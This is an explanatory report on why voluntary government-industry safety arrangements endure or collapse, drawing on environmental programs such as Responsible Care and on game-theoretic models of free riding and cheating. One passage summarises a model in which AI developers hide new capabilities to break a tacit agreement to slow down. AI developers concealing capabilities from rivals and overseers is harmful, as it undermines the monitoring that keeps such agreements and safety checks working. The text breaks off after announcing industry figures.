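# What makes voluntary government-industry safety arrangements last or fall apart

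## What a voluntary safety arrangement is and what counts as lasting

A voluntary safety arrangement is an agreement on safety practices, data or testing that no law compels a company to join. Companies may make one with a government, or an industry may run one with government backing. Governments have used such arrangements for hazards such as toxic chemicals and cyber attacks, often where a law would be hard to pass or slow to take effect. Since 2023 the US government and developers of advanced artificial intelligence have used them too.

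Most of the systematic research concerns pollution, because environmental agencies have run many of these programs. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, count more than sixty at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by the mid-2000s. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, list 312 agreements between industry and government in the EU. The count depends on the definition. The EPA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found that totals for the EPA ranged from 54 to 133, depending on the source.

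### Regulation, delegated regulation and private codes

An arrangement is voluntary if a company can decline to join without breaking the law. Regulation is not voluntary, because it binds every company in its scope. Some voluntary arrangements still bind companies tightly once they join. Börkey and Lévêque explain that in the Netherlands, each firm that joins a pollution "covenant" signs a contract that can make it liable in a civil court, and the licensing authority writes the targets into the firm's permit. German constitutional law does not let the government sign such agreements, so industry there makes declarations that the government acknowledges informally.

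A government can also keep an agreement voluntary but make it expensive to refuse. Denmark taxed industrial carbon dioxide emissions and gave energy-intensive firms back nearly all of the tax if they signed an agreement on energy efficiency. A firm that broke its agreement had to repay the rebate in full, according to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*.

Delegated regulation can look like a voluntary arrangement because a private body writes the rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), for example, is a private organization that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a 2005 US statute makes these standards mandatory once FERC approves them and lets either body enforce them, so utilities cannot opt out.

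Purely private codes have no government role. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) describes private regulation as rules that private actors make, implement and enforce to serve traditional public goals. The American Textile Manufacturers Institute started an environmental code of this kind in 1992. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, reports that the association hoped to set its members' products apart from imports, and that about a third of the members took part. Their audience was clothing brands such as The Gap and Levi's. Nash also finds that US chemical, oil and forestry companies wrote codes to keep regulators away. Such codes are less clearly private, because government influences them without signing anything.

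### What members give, and who can end it

Researchers usually sort voluntary programs by who sets the terms, which largely determines who can end them. In what Börkey and Lévêque call a unilateral commitment, companies or their trade association write the promise and can drop it. In a public voluntary scheme, an agency writes the terms, companies choose whether to accept them, and the agency can close the scheme. In a negotiated agreement, industry and government write the terms together. The government usually promises not to legislate unless the industry misses its target, so either side can end the agreement.

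Safety also depends on what members hand over, because that limits what an outsider can check. Many arrangements ask only for promises of conduct, which are easy to make. In 1991 the EPA launched 33/50, a campaign to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* explains that a company could join by writing a letter that pledged some reduction in any of them. Other examples are Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice that the chemical industry wrote for itself, and the AI commitments of 2023, which are safety promises that leading developers made to the White House. A company, an association or a government can start this kind of arrangement, and a member can usually leave by withdrawing its promise.

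Data-sharing arrangements need somebody to receive and hold the data, so an agency or an industry body normally starts them and can shut them down. A member can stop contributing, or quietly contribute less. For example, US airlines and their employees report errors and hazards to safety programs in which the aviation regulator takes part. Companies in the same sector exchange warnings of cyber threats through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). A 2015 US law gives companies that share such warnings protection from lawsuits.

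Access for testing is the most demanding commitment for a member, because outsiders examine the plant or the product itself. Either a government or an industry can set up such an arrangement, and it can end if the company refuses entry or the examiner stops coming. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) describes Mexico's Clean Industry Program, in which firms hire outside auditors to find their violations, agree with the government on a plan to correct them, and then receive two years free of inspections. US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to evaluate their plants. The newest cases are the US government's framework for testing frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and the White House accord of 2026.

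### Lasting and working

An arrangement lasts if it still exists and still has its members. It works if the members do what they promised and the danger is smaller than it would have been without the arrangement. All four combinations occur:

- **Lasting and working:** The Dutch chemical industry signed a covenant in 1993, and Börkey and Lévêque report that 114 of its 125 firms had joined and that most of the targets for 2000 were within reach.
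- **Lasting without working:** German cement makers kept to an industry-wide climate pledge of 1995, but the study summarized in Resources found that their fuel efficiency improved about as fast as it had over the previous two decades.
- **Working without lasting:** 33/50 probably hastened a fall in toxic releases, and the EPA closed it in 1996, after its target date.
- **Neither:** The EPA closed Performance Track, its "flagship" program for companies that promised to go beyond legal requirements, in 2009, two years after the Inspector General found that most members had missed their commitments.

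The Dutch example is the least secure of these, because the environment ministry itself judged the covenant a success, and meeting a target does not show what the firms would have done under ordinary licensing. The German example suggests that survival is weak evidence of success, since companies have little reason to leave an arrangement that requires no extra effort. German industry had met most of its original commitments by 2000, five years early, which points to undemanding targets.

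### Four ways of falling apart

A voluntary arrangement fails most visibly when members leave. By Coglianese and Nash's figures, Performance Track admitted 783 facilities in total and had 547 when the agency closed it, so about three in ten had already left, for whatever reason.

Nominal compliance, or staying a member without doing what membership requires, is harder to see because the membership list doesn't change. The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry where companies recorded their cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Research cited in Coglianese and Nash's 2016 survey found "highly selective reporting", with participants reporting reductions while their emissions rose. The department had not monitored them closely enough to prevent this.

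Sometimes the government withdraws from an arrangement. On March 16, 2009, Lisa Jackson, the EPA administrator in the new Obama administration, halted Performance Track by memorandum, saying it came from "a different era". EPA's *Notice To Terminate the National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2009) made the closure final on May 14 and ended the low priority for routine inspections for all members, including those that had kept every commitment.

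Replacement by law also ends a voluntary arrangement, but it may count as a success. NERC was founded in June 1968, 31 months after a blackout that cut power to 30 million people, according to POWER's *Mandatory reliability rules are coming are you ready to comply*. Its standards were voluntary for decades. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces proposals for a mandatory system to draft bills of 1998, but Congress acted only after the blackout of August 2003, which affected 50 million people. NERC's chief executive told ElectricNet (2007) that voluntary guidelines had "worked very well to a point, but they were not enough", because one company's mistake could affect the rest. Much of the voluntary work survived. NERC submitted 102 standards for federal approval in 2006, including 90 it had introduced a year earlier for voluntary compliance,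 according to its own timeline.

Withdrawal and replacement can also happen together. In 2010 the EPA ended Climate Leaders, a program in which companies measured their greenhouse gas emissions and set goals for cutting them. The agency cited new mandatory reporting rules as one reason. Those rules required companies to report emissions but not to cut them, so they replaced only part of the program.

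### Why it is hard to judge whether a program worked

Coglianese and Nash treat a program's effectiveness as the number of participants multiplied by the average effect on each. Participants are easy to count, but finding the average effect requires estimating what the same companies would have done without the program, which nobody can observe.

Comparing members with non-members is the obvious substitute, but members choose to join. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, point out that this decision may itself correlate with the outcome under study. If the "gap" is how much more members improved than non-members, then:

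gap = effect on members + difference that would have existed anyway − effect on non-members

The middle term is the self-selection problem. It is positive when the companies that join were already planning to improve, so the program gets credit for improvements they would have made anyway. It can also be negative. Harrison cites an argument from energy conservation research that subsidies attract participants who would otherwise have done less than their neighbours. Some programs select for a trait that has little to do with performance. Coglianese and Nash found that the trait that most distinguished Performance Track's members was a tendency to reach out to government and community groups.

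*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016) examined Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative and found that an invitation to join produced a significant decline in a facility's air emissions, whether or not the facility accepted. Comparing facilities that joined with those that refused would miss the effect of the invitation itself.

These corrections can change a verdict completely. Advocates of voluntary programs often credit 33/50 with a 55 percent cut in toxic releases. Harrison narrowed the figure in steps:

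| What the figure counts | Reduction |
|---|---|
| All firms, 1988 to 1995 | 55% |
| All firms, 1990 to 1995, as a share of 1990 releases | 47% |
| Members only, as a share of all firms' 1990 releases | 32% |
| Members' cuts beyond the non-members' rate, as a share of all firms' 1990 releases | 11% |

Harrison compared the 55 percent cut in members' releases from 1990 to 1995 with the 36 percent cut in non-members' releases. Members produced roughly 58 percent of all releases in 1990, so the difference of 19 percentage points comes to about 11 percent of that year's total.

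Harrison puts the program's true effect lower still. The largest polluters faced the most public pressure to cut and were also the most likely to join, and a treaty on ozone-depleting substances was already forcing cuts in two of the 17 chemicals. The Ohio finding suggests the effect could be larger, since invitations to 33/50 may have led some firms that declined to cut emissions anyway. Other studies of 33/50 disagree widely. One that Coglianese and Nash review attributes a 28 percent reduction over three years to participation, and another finds that firms made most of the cuts before the program began. A third, which left out the two treaty chemicals, found that participation led to higher emissions. The program most plausibly had a small benefit, but the evidence does not settle whether it lowered or raised emissions.

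Existing trends can also distort evaluations that have no comparison group. The EPA measured 33/50's results from 1988, so more than a quarter of the reported reduction came before the program's launch. A similar Canadian program, Accelerated Reduction/Elimination of Toxics, let each facility choose a starting year from 1988 onward, so a company could pick a year when its releases were unusually high. Participants reported a 67 percent cut by the end of 1998, but Harrison calculates that about half of it came before the program's launch in 1994.

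The members often also supply the evidence. The European Commission reviewed 137 voluntary agreements in 1997 and found that 118 did not require firms to report the results of their monitoring, and 47 required no monitoring at all. Harrison observes that a company hoping to avoid regulation has a motive to exaggerate its progress and its willingness to continue unprompted. Agencies have not always tried to correct for this. According to EPA's *Voluntary Programs Could Benefit from Internal Policy Controls* (2007), the agency had no general policy requiring its voluntary programs to collect comparable data or undergo regular evaluation.

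Accident prevention is harder still to evaluate. Researchers can measure the chemicals that factories release each year, but reactor meltdowns are so rare that a decade without one may reflect good practice or luck. Evaluators then have to rely on inspection results and reports of lesser incidents, and much of this evidence comes from the members or from bodies they fund.

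## Why companies join, cheat or leave

Companies in the same industry share a reputation, so an accident at one can cost all of them money. Each company therefore has a reason to want its industry to be safe, but much less reason to pay for its own share of that safety, because it benefits from its competitors' care whether or not it takes any itself. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem, in which the group gains if everybody contributes but each member gains more by letting the others pay.

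### Shared reputation

On December 3, 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that other chemical companies' shares fell too. The public had already been losing trust in the industry. Favorable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox). Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

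In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how accidents at US chemical plants and refineries affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. An accident at one company hurt the others more after Bhopal than before it, and the harm shrank again after the industry launched Responsible Care in 1989. Other changes around that time could explain part of the drop, but accidents at member companies also did less damage to the rest of the industry than accidents at non-members, which is harder to attribute to a general trend.

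Companies can suffer less damage to their reputations without having fewer accidents. Barnett and King point out that an industry body can also protect its members through lobbying and public relations, and Responsible Care came with thousands of plant tours and a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign.

In other industries too, one company's failure can hurt its rivals. Studies that Barnett and King review found that one company's drug recall lowered the value of 50 rivals' shares by 1 percent, and that General Motors lost more from a recall at Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

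Outsiders blame the whole industry mainly because they can't tell careful companies from careless ones. The US government didn't know which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. Activists may target a company because it is large and well known, even if its record is better than its rivals'. Lenox argues that a careful company can't easily escape this blame by publishing its own data, because outsiders have no comparable figures from its competitors and the data may only give activists more to criticize.

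*Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine producers, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that the worst performer sets the level for everyone. A company therefore has a strong reason to be careful when all the others are, because its lapse alone can ruin the industry's reputation. Once another company has lapsed, being careful achieves little.

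### Letting others pay

Suppose an industry has 20 similar companies. Each company that takes proper precautions spends 10 and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 1 to every company, including itself. If all 20 do this, each gains 20 and pays 10, so each is 10 better off. But a company that stops saves 10 and loses only 1. The other 19 face the same choice, and if they all stop, the whole gain disappears.

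Economists call this free riding. It also affects trade associations' other work. Nash notes, for example, that companies can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining. She finds that associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public or government considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

Very large companies are a partial exception. King and Lenox, following the economist Mancur Olson, argue that a company such as DuPont has so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it gains from contributing even if others free ride. This fits their data on roughly 1,500 US chemical companies, in which Responsible Care's members tended to be larger, more concentrated in chemicals and better known to the business students they surveyed. Lenox suspects that the program would have collapsed if companies like Dow and DuPont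 had left, while outsiders barely noticed the absence of small ones.

Some communities stop free riding by punishing it themselves. In parts of New England, lobster fishers cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. Companies have fewer options, because the law forbids them to destroy a rival's property and antitrust rules prevent them from organizing a boycott. They can expel a member, but Lenox observes that a member can avoid any other punishment by leaving first.

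### Adverse selection and moral hazard

A company that joins can also cheat, which in this case means nominal compliance. Two terms from the economics of insurance describe how this damages an arrangement:

- **Adverse selection** occurs when the worst performers are the most eager to join, because they have the most use for the cover that membership gives.
- **Moral hazard** occurs when members take less care once they have that cover.

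King and Lenox describe membership as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike. Membership also helps protect a company after an accident, because the company can tell a court or a journalist that it was following the industry's accepted practice. This defense only helps while outsiders can't check what the company did.

To test for adverse selection, King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with what its size and type of production would predict. Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and so were companies in dirtier parts of the industry. Dirty companies may have joined to use membership as cover, or because they had the most to learn from the program, and the membership data can't separate the two explanations. King and Lenox saw no rush of dirty companies into the program or of clean ones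 out of it between 1991 and 1996, although a simple theory of adverse selection would predict that the problem would get worse over time.

A comparison of four trade association programs, summarized by Lenox, suggests that adverse selection can be avoided. In at least one program, cleaner companies were more likely to join, and the programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. On moral hazard, King and Lenox found no evidence that members of Responsible Care cut their emissions faster than non-members.

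Lenox sorts companies into four groups. Leaders join and do what the program requires, laggards join but don't do it, and free riders do neither. Loners run their plants safely but stay out, sometimes because joining a program full of polluters would harm their reputation. A program's member list therefore leaves out some of the safest companies and includes some of the least safe.

### When repeated dealings sustain cooperation

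Companies in an industry deal with each other for years, which gives them a chance to respond to cheating. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Here, cooperating means keeping a safety promise. The game has four payoffs:

- T = 5 for defecting while the other player cooperates (the temptation)
- R = 3 for each player if both cooperate (the reward)
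- P = 1 for each player if both defect (the punishment)
- S = 0 for cooperating while the other player defects

In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Now suppose the game repeats without a known end, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the current one. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower if the player is impatient or expects the game to end soon.

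Cooperating in every round is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the minimum is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half, so a company must value the next round at least half as much as the current one to keep cooperating. It may value the next round less than that if it expects the next administration to close the program.

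Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experiments with 2,415 participants. In the first round of the seventh repeated game, 49 percent of participants cooperated when the condition held and 14 percent when it didn't.

The shortfall arises partly because players don't know what the other will do, and they lose out if they cooperate alone. Under a stricter condition, cooperating must be the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or to defect throughout. With the payoffs above, this raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to 0.6. Even where the stricter condition held, only 56 percent cooperated.

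### Many members and hidden conduct

Adding more players doesn't by itself make cooperation harder. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, explains that if everyone can see what everyone else does, and all of them stop cooperating after a single defection, the minimum weight players must give future payoffs for cooperation to last (the minimum discount factor) is the same for any group size.

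When members see only a noisy overall result, such as the level of pollution in a shared river, one member's conduct rarely makes a visible difference, especially in a large group. In a standard version of the problem, the greatest chance that one member's conduct tips the result shrinks with the square root of the number of members, so it is about ten times smaller in a group of 400 than in a group of four. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) similarly shows that if what players observe reveals very little about any one of them, they behave in every round almost as if they would never meet again.

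Punishing the whole group for a bad result works especially badly. Chance will make some members appear to fail, so a strict threshold would mean repeatedly punishing a group that was mostly complying. A lenient threshold avoids this, but then one member's conduct almost never determines whether the group is punished. The prospect of new regulation has this weakness, since a new law would also bind the companies that kept their promises.

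Information about individual members is a better basis for punishment. Wolitzky notes that checking a random sample of members in each period can be enough if the sample is large enough for the group and the members are patient. This is a theoretical argument for random inspections.

Hidden conduct can also undermine cooperation between just two companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers that each choose how fast to advance. If the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome among those compared. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, and when the risk is high, only restraint is.

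The model then lets each company hide new capabilities until it deploys them. The longer these stay hidden, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, so breaking a tacit agreement to slow down becomes more attractive. The model assumes that companies care only about profit. According to the paper, restraint would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

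### A model of complying, cheating and leaving

A simple model can combine these incentives. It uses arbitrary numbers for illustration and describes one company that is already a member, taking the other companies' behavior as given.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit to every company when all comply, such as a better industry reputation | Any |
| m | Part of B that depends on this company's own compliance | 1 |
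| g | Benefit of the membership label | 5 |
| r | Benefit that only contributors get | 3 |
| c | Cost of complying | 10 |
| l | Expected legal cost of taking part | 0 or 4 |
| ps | Expected penalty for cheating: the chance of being caught, p, times the penalty, s | 7 or 0 |
| x | Exit cost | 3 or 1 |

The company's three options are worth:

- **Comply:** B + g + r − c − l
- **Cheat:** B − m + g − ps
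- **Leave:** B − m − x

The legal cost falls only on a company that complies. The idea is that lawsuits would draw on what a company discloses, and a cheater discloses little. Comparing the options in pairs gives three conditions:

- Complying beats cheating if m + r + ps > c + l.
- Complying beats leaving if m + g + r + x > c + l.
- Cheating beats leaving if g + x > ps.

B cancels out of all three, so a good industry reputation, however valuable, affects the company's choice only through m, the small part that depends on the company's own conduct. The label, g, gives the company no reason to comply rather than cheat, because cheaters have the label too.

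The next table shows each option's value relative to B.

| Situation | Comply | Cheat | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l = 0, ps = 7, x = 3 | −2 | −3 | −4 | Comply |
| l = 4, ps = 7, x = 3 | −6 | −3 | −4 | Cheat |
| l = 0, ps = 0, x = 3 | −2 | 4 | −4 | Cheat |
| l = 4, ps = 7, x = 1 | −6 | −3 | −2 | Leave |

In the first situation the company complies, but complying is only slightly better than its next best option. A legal cost of 4 makes complying the worst option, so the company stays but cheats. It also cheats if there is no legal cost but the penalty is removed. If the legal cost is 4 and leaving costs only 1, the company leaves. In the second situation, the company cheats only because cheaters escape the legal cost. If that cost applied to them too, cheating would be worth −7 and the company would leave.

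Without checking, exit costs keep companies in the arrangement but don't stop them from cheating. The exit cost, x, doesn't appear in the comparison between complying and cheating. With no penalty for cheating, raising x from 3 to 100 would stop the company from ever leaving, but it would still cheat.

Penalties have the opposite weakness, because a member can escape them by leaving. With a legal cost of 4 and an exit cost of 3, raising the expected penalty above 8 makes the company leave rather than comply. Pressure alone would secure compliance only if the expected penalty were above 10 and the exit cost above 5. Removing the legal cost would also secure compliance, with the original penalty and exit cost.

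The model also reproduces the patterns in the chemical industry. A company that has never joined has no exit cost, so it will join and cheat whenever the label is worth more than the expected penalty. Without penalties, any company that values the label has a reason to join, and the worst performers probably value it most. A very large company may comply anyway. If m is 8 instead of 1, complying is worth −2 and cheating −3, even with no penalty or legal cost.

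### What the model leaves out

Some managers sincerely want their plants to be safe and would pay for safety without any reward. Lenox doubts this is common, since shareholders may remove such managers and competitors with lower costs may drive their companies out of business. He allows, though, that owners of a private company can accept lower returns. Laboratory evidence also suggests a limited role for sincere motives. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where repeated play could sustain cooperation, people who were more generous in other games didn't cooperate more. But how participants behave when playing for small sums is a poor guide to how an engineer who might be responsible for deaths would behave.

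The model also omits professional norms. King and Lenox set out the case that an industry body can change its members' behavior without formal penalties. Executives may feel embarrassed when their peers see poor results, and staff may come to regard good practice as part of the job. Members may also learn cheaper ways to comply. The model could partly account for embarrassment as a larger ps and for cheaper methods as a smaller c. A change in what people value is harder to include because the model treats the company's preferences as fixed.

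The government isn't a player in these situations, although it may supply several of the benefits. It can promise fewer inspections or legal protection and later break its word, as the EPA did with members of Performance Track who had kept every commitment. Suppose the government provides the contributors' benefit, r, in the first situation above. The company does better by complying than by cheating only if it expects that benefit to be worth more than 2. Since the full benefit is worth 3, the company will cheat once it thinks the chance of receiving it is below two in three.

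## Checking and penalties in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Checking means finding out whether a member complies. A penalty is anything that leaves a member worse off for not complying, such as a fine, expulsion, embarrassment in front of other executives or the loss of a customer. Each is weak without the other, because a company tempted to cheat weighs the penalty by its chance of getting caught. In the earlier model of a company that can comply, cheat or leave, an expected penalty above 6 makes the company comply if it faces no legal cost. An association that catches one cheater in ten would therefore need a penalty above 60. If it catches every cheater but the penalty is only 2, a company still gains by cheating.

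Responsible Care had little checking and few penalties for its first 15 years, and then the industry made outside audits compulsory. Researchers have been able to study the program's results because US chemical plants above a certain size must report their toxic releases to the EPA every year, whether or not their owners belong to the program.

### Origins and codes

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association launched the first Responsible Care program in 1985, soon after the Bhopal disaster. The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), adopted the program in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. By then, gas had also leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and the industry expected stricter regulation. Insurers added to the pressure. Barnett and King quote a broker who said in 1985 that Bhopal had given underwriters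 "an excuse to say no", even to chemical businesses that posed no danger to the public.

The US association made participation a condition of membership. In the late 1990s it had about 180 member companies, which produced most of the industry's output by volume. They had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered:

- informing local communities and preparing for emergencies
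- preventing pollution
- process safety, such as preventing leaks and explosions
- employees' health and safety
- transporting chemicals
- the safety of products after sale, including how customers handle them

The codes specified what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. An auditor would have struggled to find violations of a code worded this loosely.

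### Self-reporting

At first, each member company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify these reports. The association wrote in one publication that companies "move at the pace that's right for them", but it expected them to report continued progress.

Penalties were just as weak. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the program, but by the late 1990s it had never done so, partly because of antitrust rules. Instead it contacted slow members and offered them help. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1994, Cunningham's Australian study of the program, *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective-action problems among its weaknesses.

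The association could apply pressure informally. It held thousands of meetings a year, where a company with poor results might have to explain itself to its peers. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that chief executives of leading companies used quarterly regional meetings to press their counterparts to adopt and follow the codes.

In 1996 the association added a voluntary peer review. Reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems, but they didn't measure a plant's emissions or look for legal violations (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

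### Did members cut their pollution?

King and Lenox tested whether informal pressure was enough. They tracked emissions at 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting them by toxicity so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over that period, but relative to other plants of similar size and type, Responsible Care members' plants improved more slowly than non-members'.

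This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for all differences between companies that stayed constant over time. But that test relied only on companies that joined or left the program during the period, and few did. The results provide no evidence that the program sped up its members' progress, and they leave open whether it slowed that progress.

King and Lenox also found that the industry as a whole improved faster after the program began, while the program's members improved at about the same rate as before. They suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, it could have reduced the industry's total emissions even though members look worse in the comparison. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

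Self-selection could also distort the comparison. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this with a larger study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used instruments, factors that make a company more likely to join but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's first set of instruments came from a company's other plants. An earlier draft of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow now has to cut pollution there anyway, so promising to do so costs it less, and it becomes more likely to join Responsible Care. Its plant in Louisiana then enters the program too, for reasons unrelated to conditions there. Researchers can compare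 plants like this one with similar plants whose owners had less reason to join.

This method can't cover companies with only one plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used two other factors: whether a company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how common participation was in its part of the industry. A company that joined the association before 1989 can't have joined because of the program.

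The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. Membership also raised pollution relative to the size of a plant's operations, by 15.1 percent.

The instruments depend on assumptions that could be wrong. If Dow copied cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, the Louisiana plant would improve for reasons unrelated to the program. This would make the program look better than it was, so it can't explain the increase. More seriously, long-standing members of the association may have owned older plants that were harder to clean up. The draft's models include each plant's earlier pollution, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

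The size of the increase is also uncertain. In the draft, covering 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no change on average, and only some of their analyses showed increases of 7 to 9 percent. Neither the draft nor the final paper found an average reduction. An increase would fit the theory of moral hazard.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The evidence on accidents is more favorable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members' plants. But after correcting for self-selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership had reduced accidents by 69.3 percent.

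Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrument for membership was the share of a company's toxic releases that the law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Companies had to cut these pollutants whether or not they joined, so those with a large share had less extra to do if they joined a program that asked them to reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that this share has no direct effect on accidents, because the equipment that burns or absorbs pollutants is separate from the measures that prevent falls or explosions.

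The table shows their estimates of how many accidents members' plants would have had each year with and without the program.

| Type of accident | Per 100 plants without the program | Per 100 plants with the program |
|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process failures, or accidents involving violations related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

These figures can't all be right, because the accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first and so can't be more common. The first two effects were significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard, and the effect on fatal accidents wasn't significant. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. The program probably did prevent some accidents,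 but the figure of 69.3 percent is far more precise than the data allow.

The program may have reduced accidents but not pollution because companies gain more from preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing them is cheap and saves companies money on insurance and legal claims. Managers can achieve a lot by being more attentive, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution often means redesigning a production process or buying new equipment, and the company may gain nothing from doing so for chemicals that the law doesn't restrict. A signed report and some pressure from other executives may be enough to make companies do what already benefits them, but the association would have needed stronger checks and penalties where compliance is expensive.

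### Outside auditors

In 2002 the association announced a major reform. By then, according to Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 75 percent of the program's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. Outside support was weakening, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from the program.

The association introduced a standard management system and required independent auditors to certify it. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years. Auditors visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants to check that it sets environmental and safety goals, measures its progress and corrects problems, but the standard doesn't set emissions limits.

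To test whether certification helped, Vidovic and colleagues compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed emissions equally at both groups of plants, such as a recession or a new law.

In a draft circulated in May 2013, Vidovic and colleagues found that certification led to a significant fall in emissions. In their December draft, the average effect was no longer significant, although there were signs of improvement in 2009 and 2010. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), supersedes both drafts. It covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically discernible effect on emissions in a variety of models.

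Certification doesn't seem to have prevented accidents either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

These studies can't rule out a small benefit, and they tested only what certification added to the existing program. Audits have had better results elsewhere. Two of the studies that Vidovic and colleagues review found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut their pollution more than other plants. Responsible Care's certification was modeled on that standard but was mandatory for members, whereas the companies that chose to seek ISO 14001 may have been more serious about improving.

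The most likely reason for the disappointing results is that auditors checked companies' management systems rather than their pollution. A company can have a well-documented system and still release as much pollution as before. It is also unclear what a company risked by performing badly. Barnett and King cite reports that the association disciplined some members after a change of leadership, but Vidovic and colleagues write that it had never expelled a member for non-compliance. Outside auditors of AI companies could similarly miss safety problems if they review a company's procedures without testing its models.

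King later took a more favorable view. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he reports that he, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the studies of certification, because a company can generate less toxic waste without releasing less into the air.

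### The industry's figures

The American Chemistry Council (ACC) answers its critics with data from its members. The environmental figures below come from its *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025), and the safety figures come from its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026).

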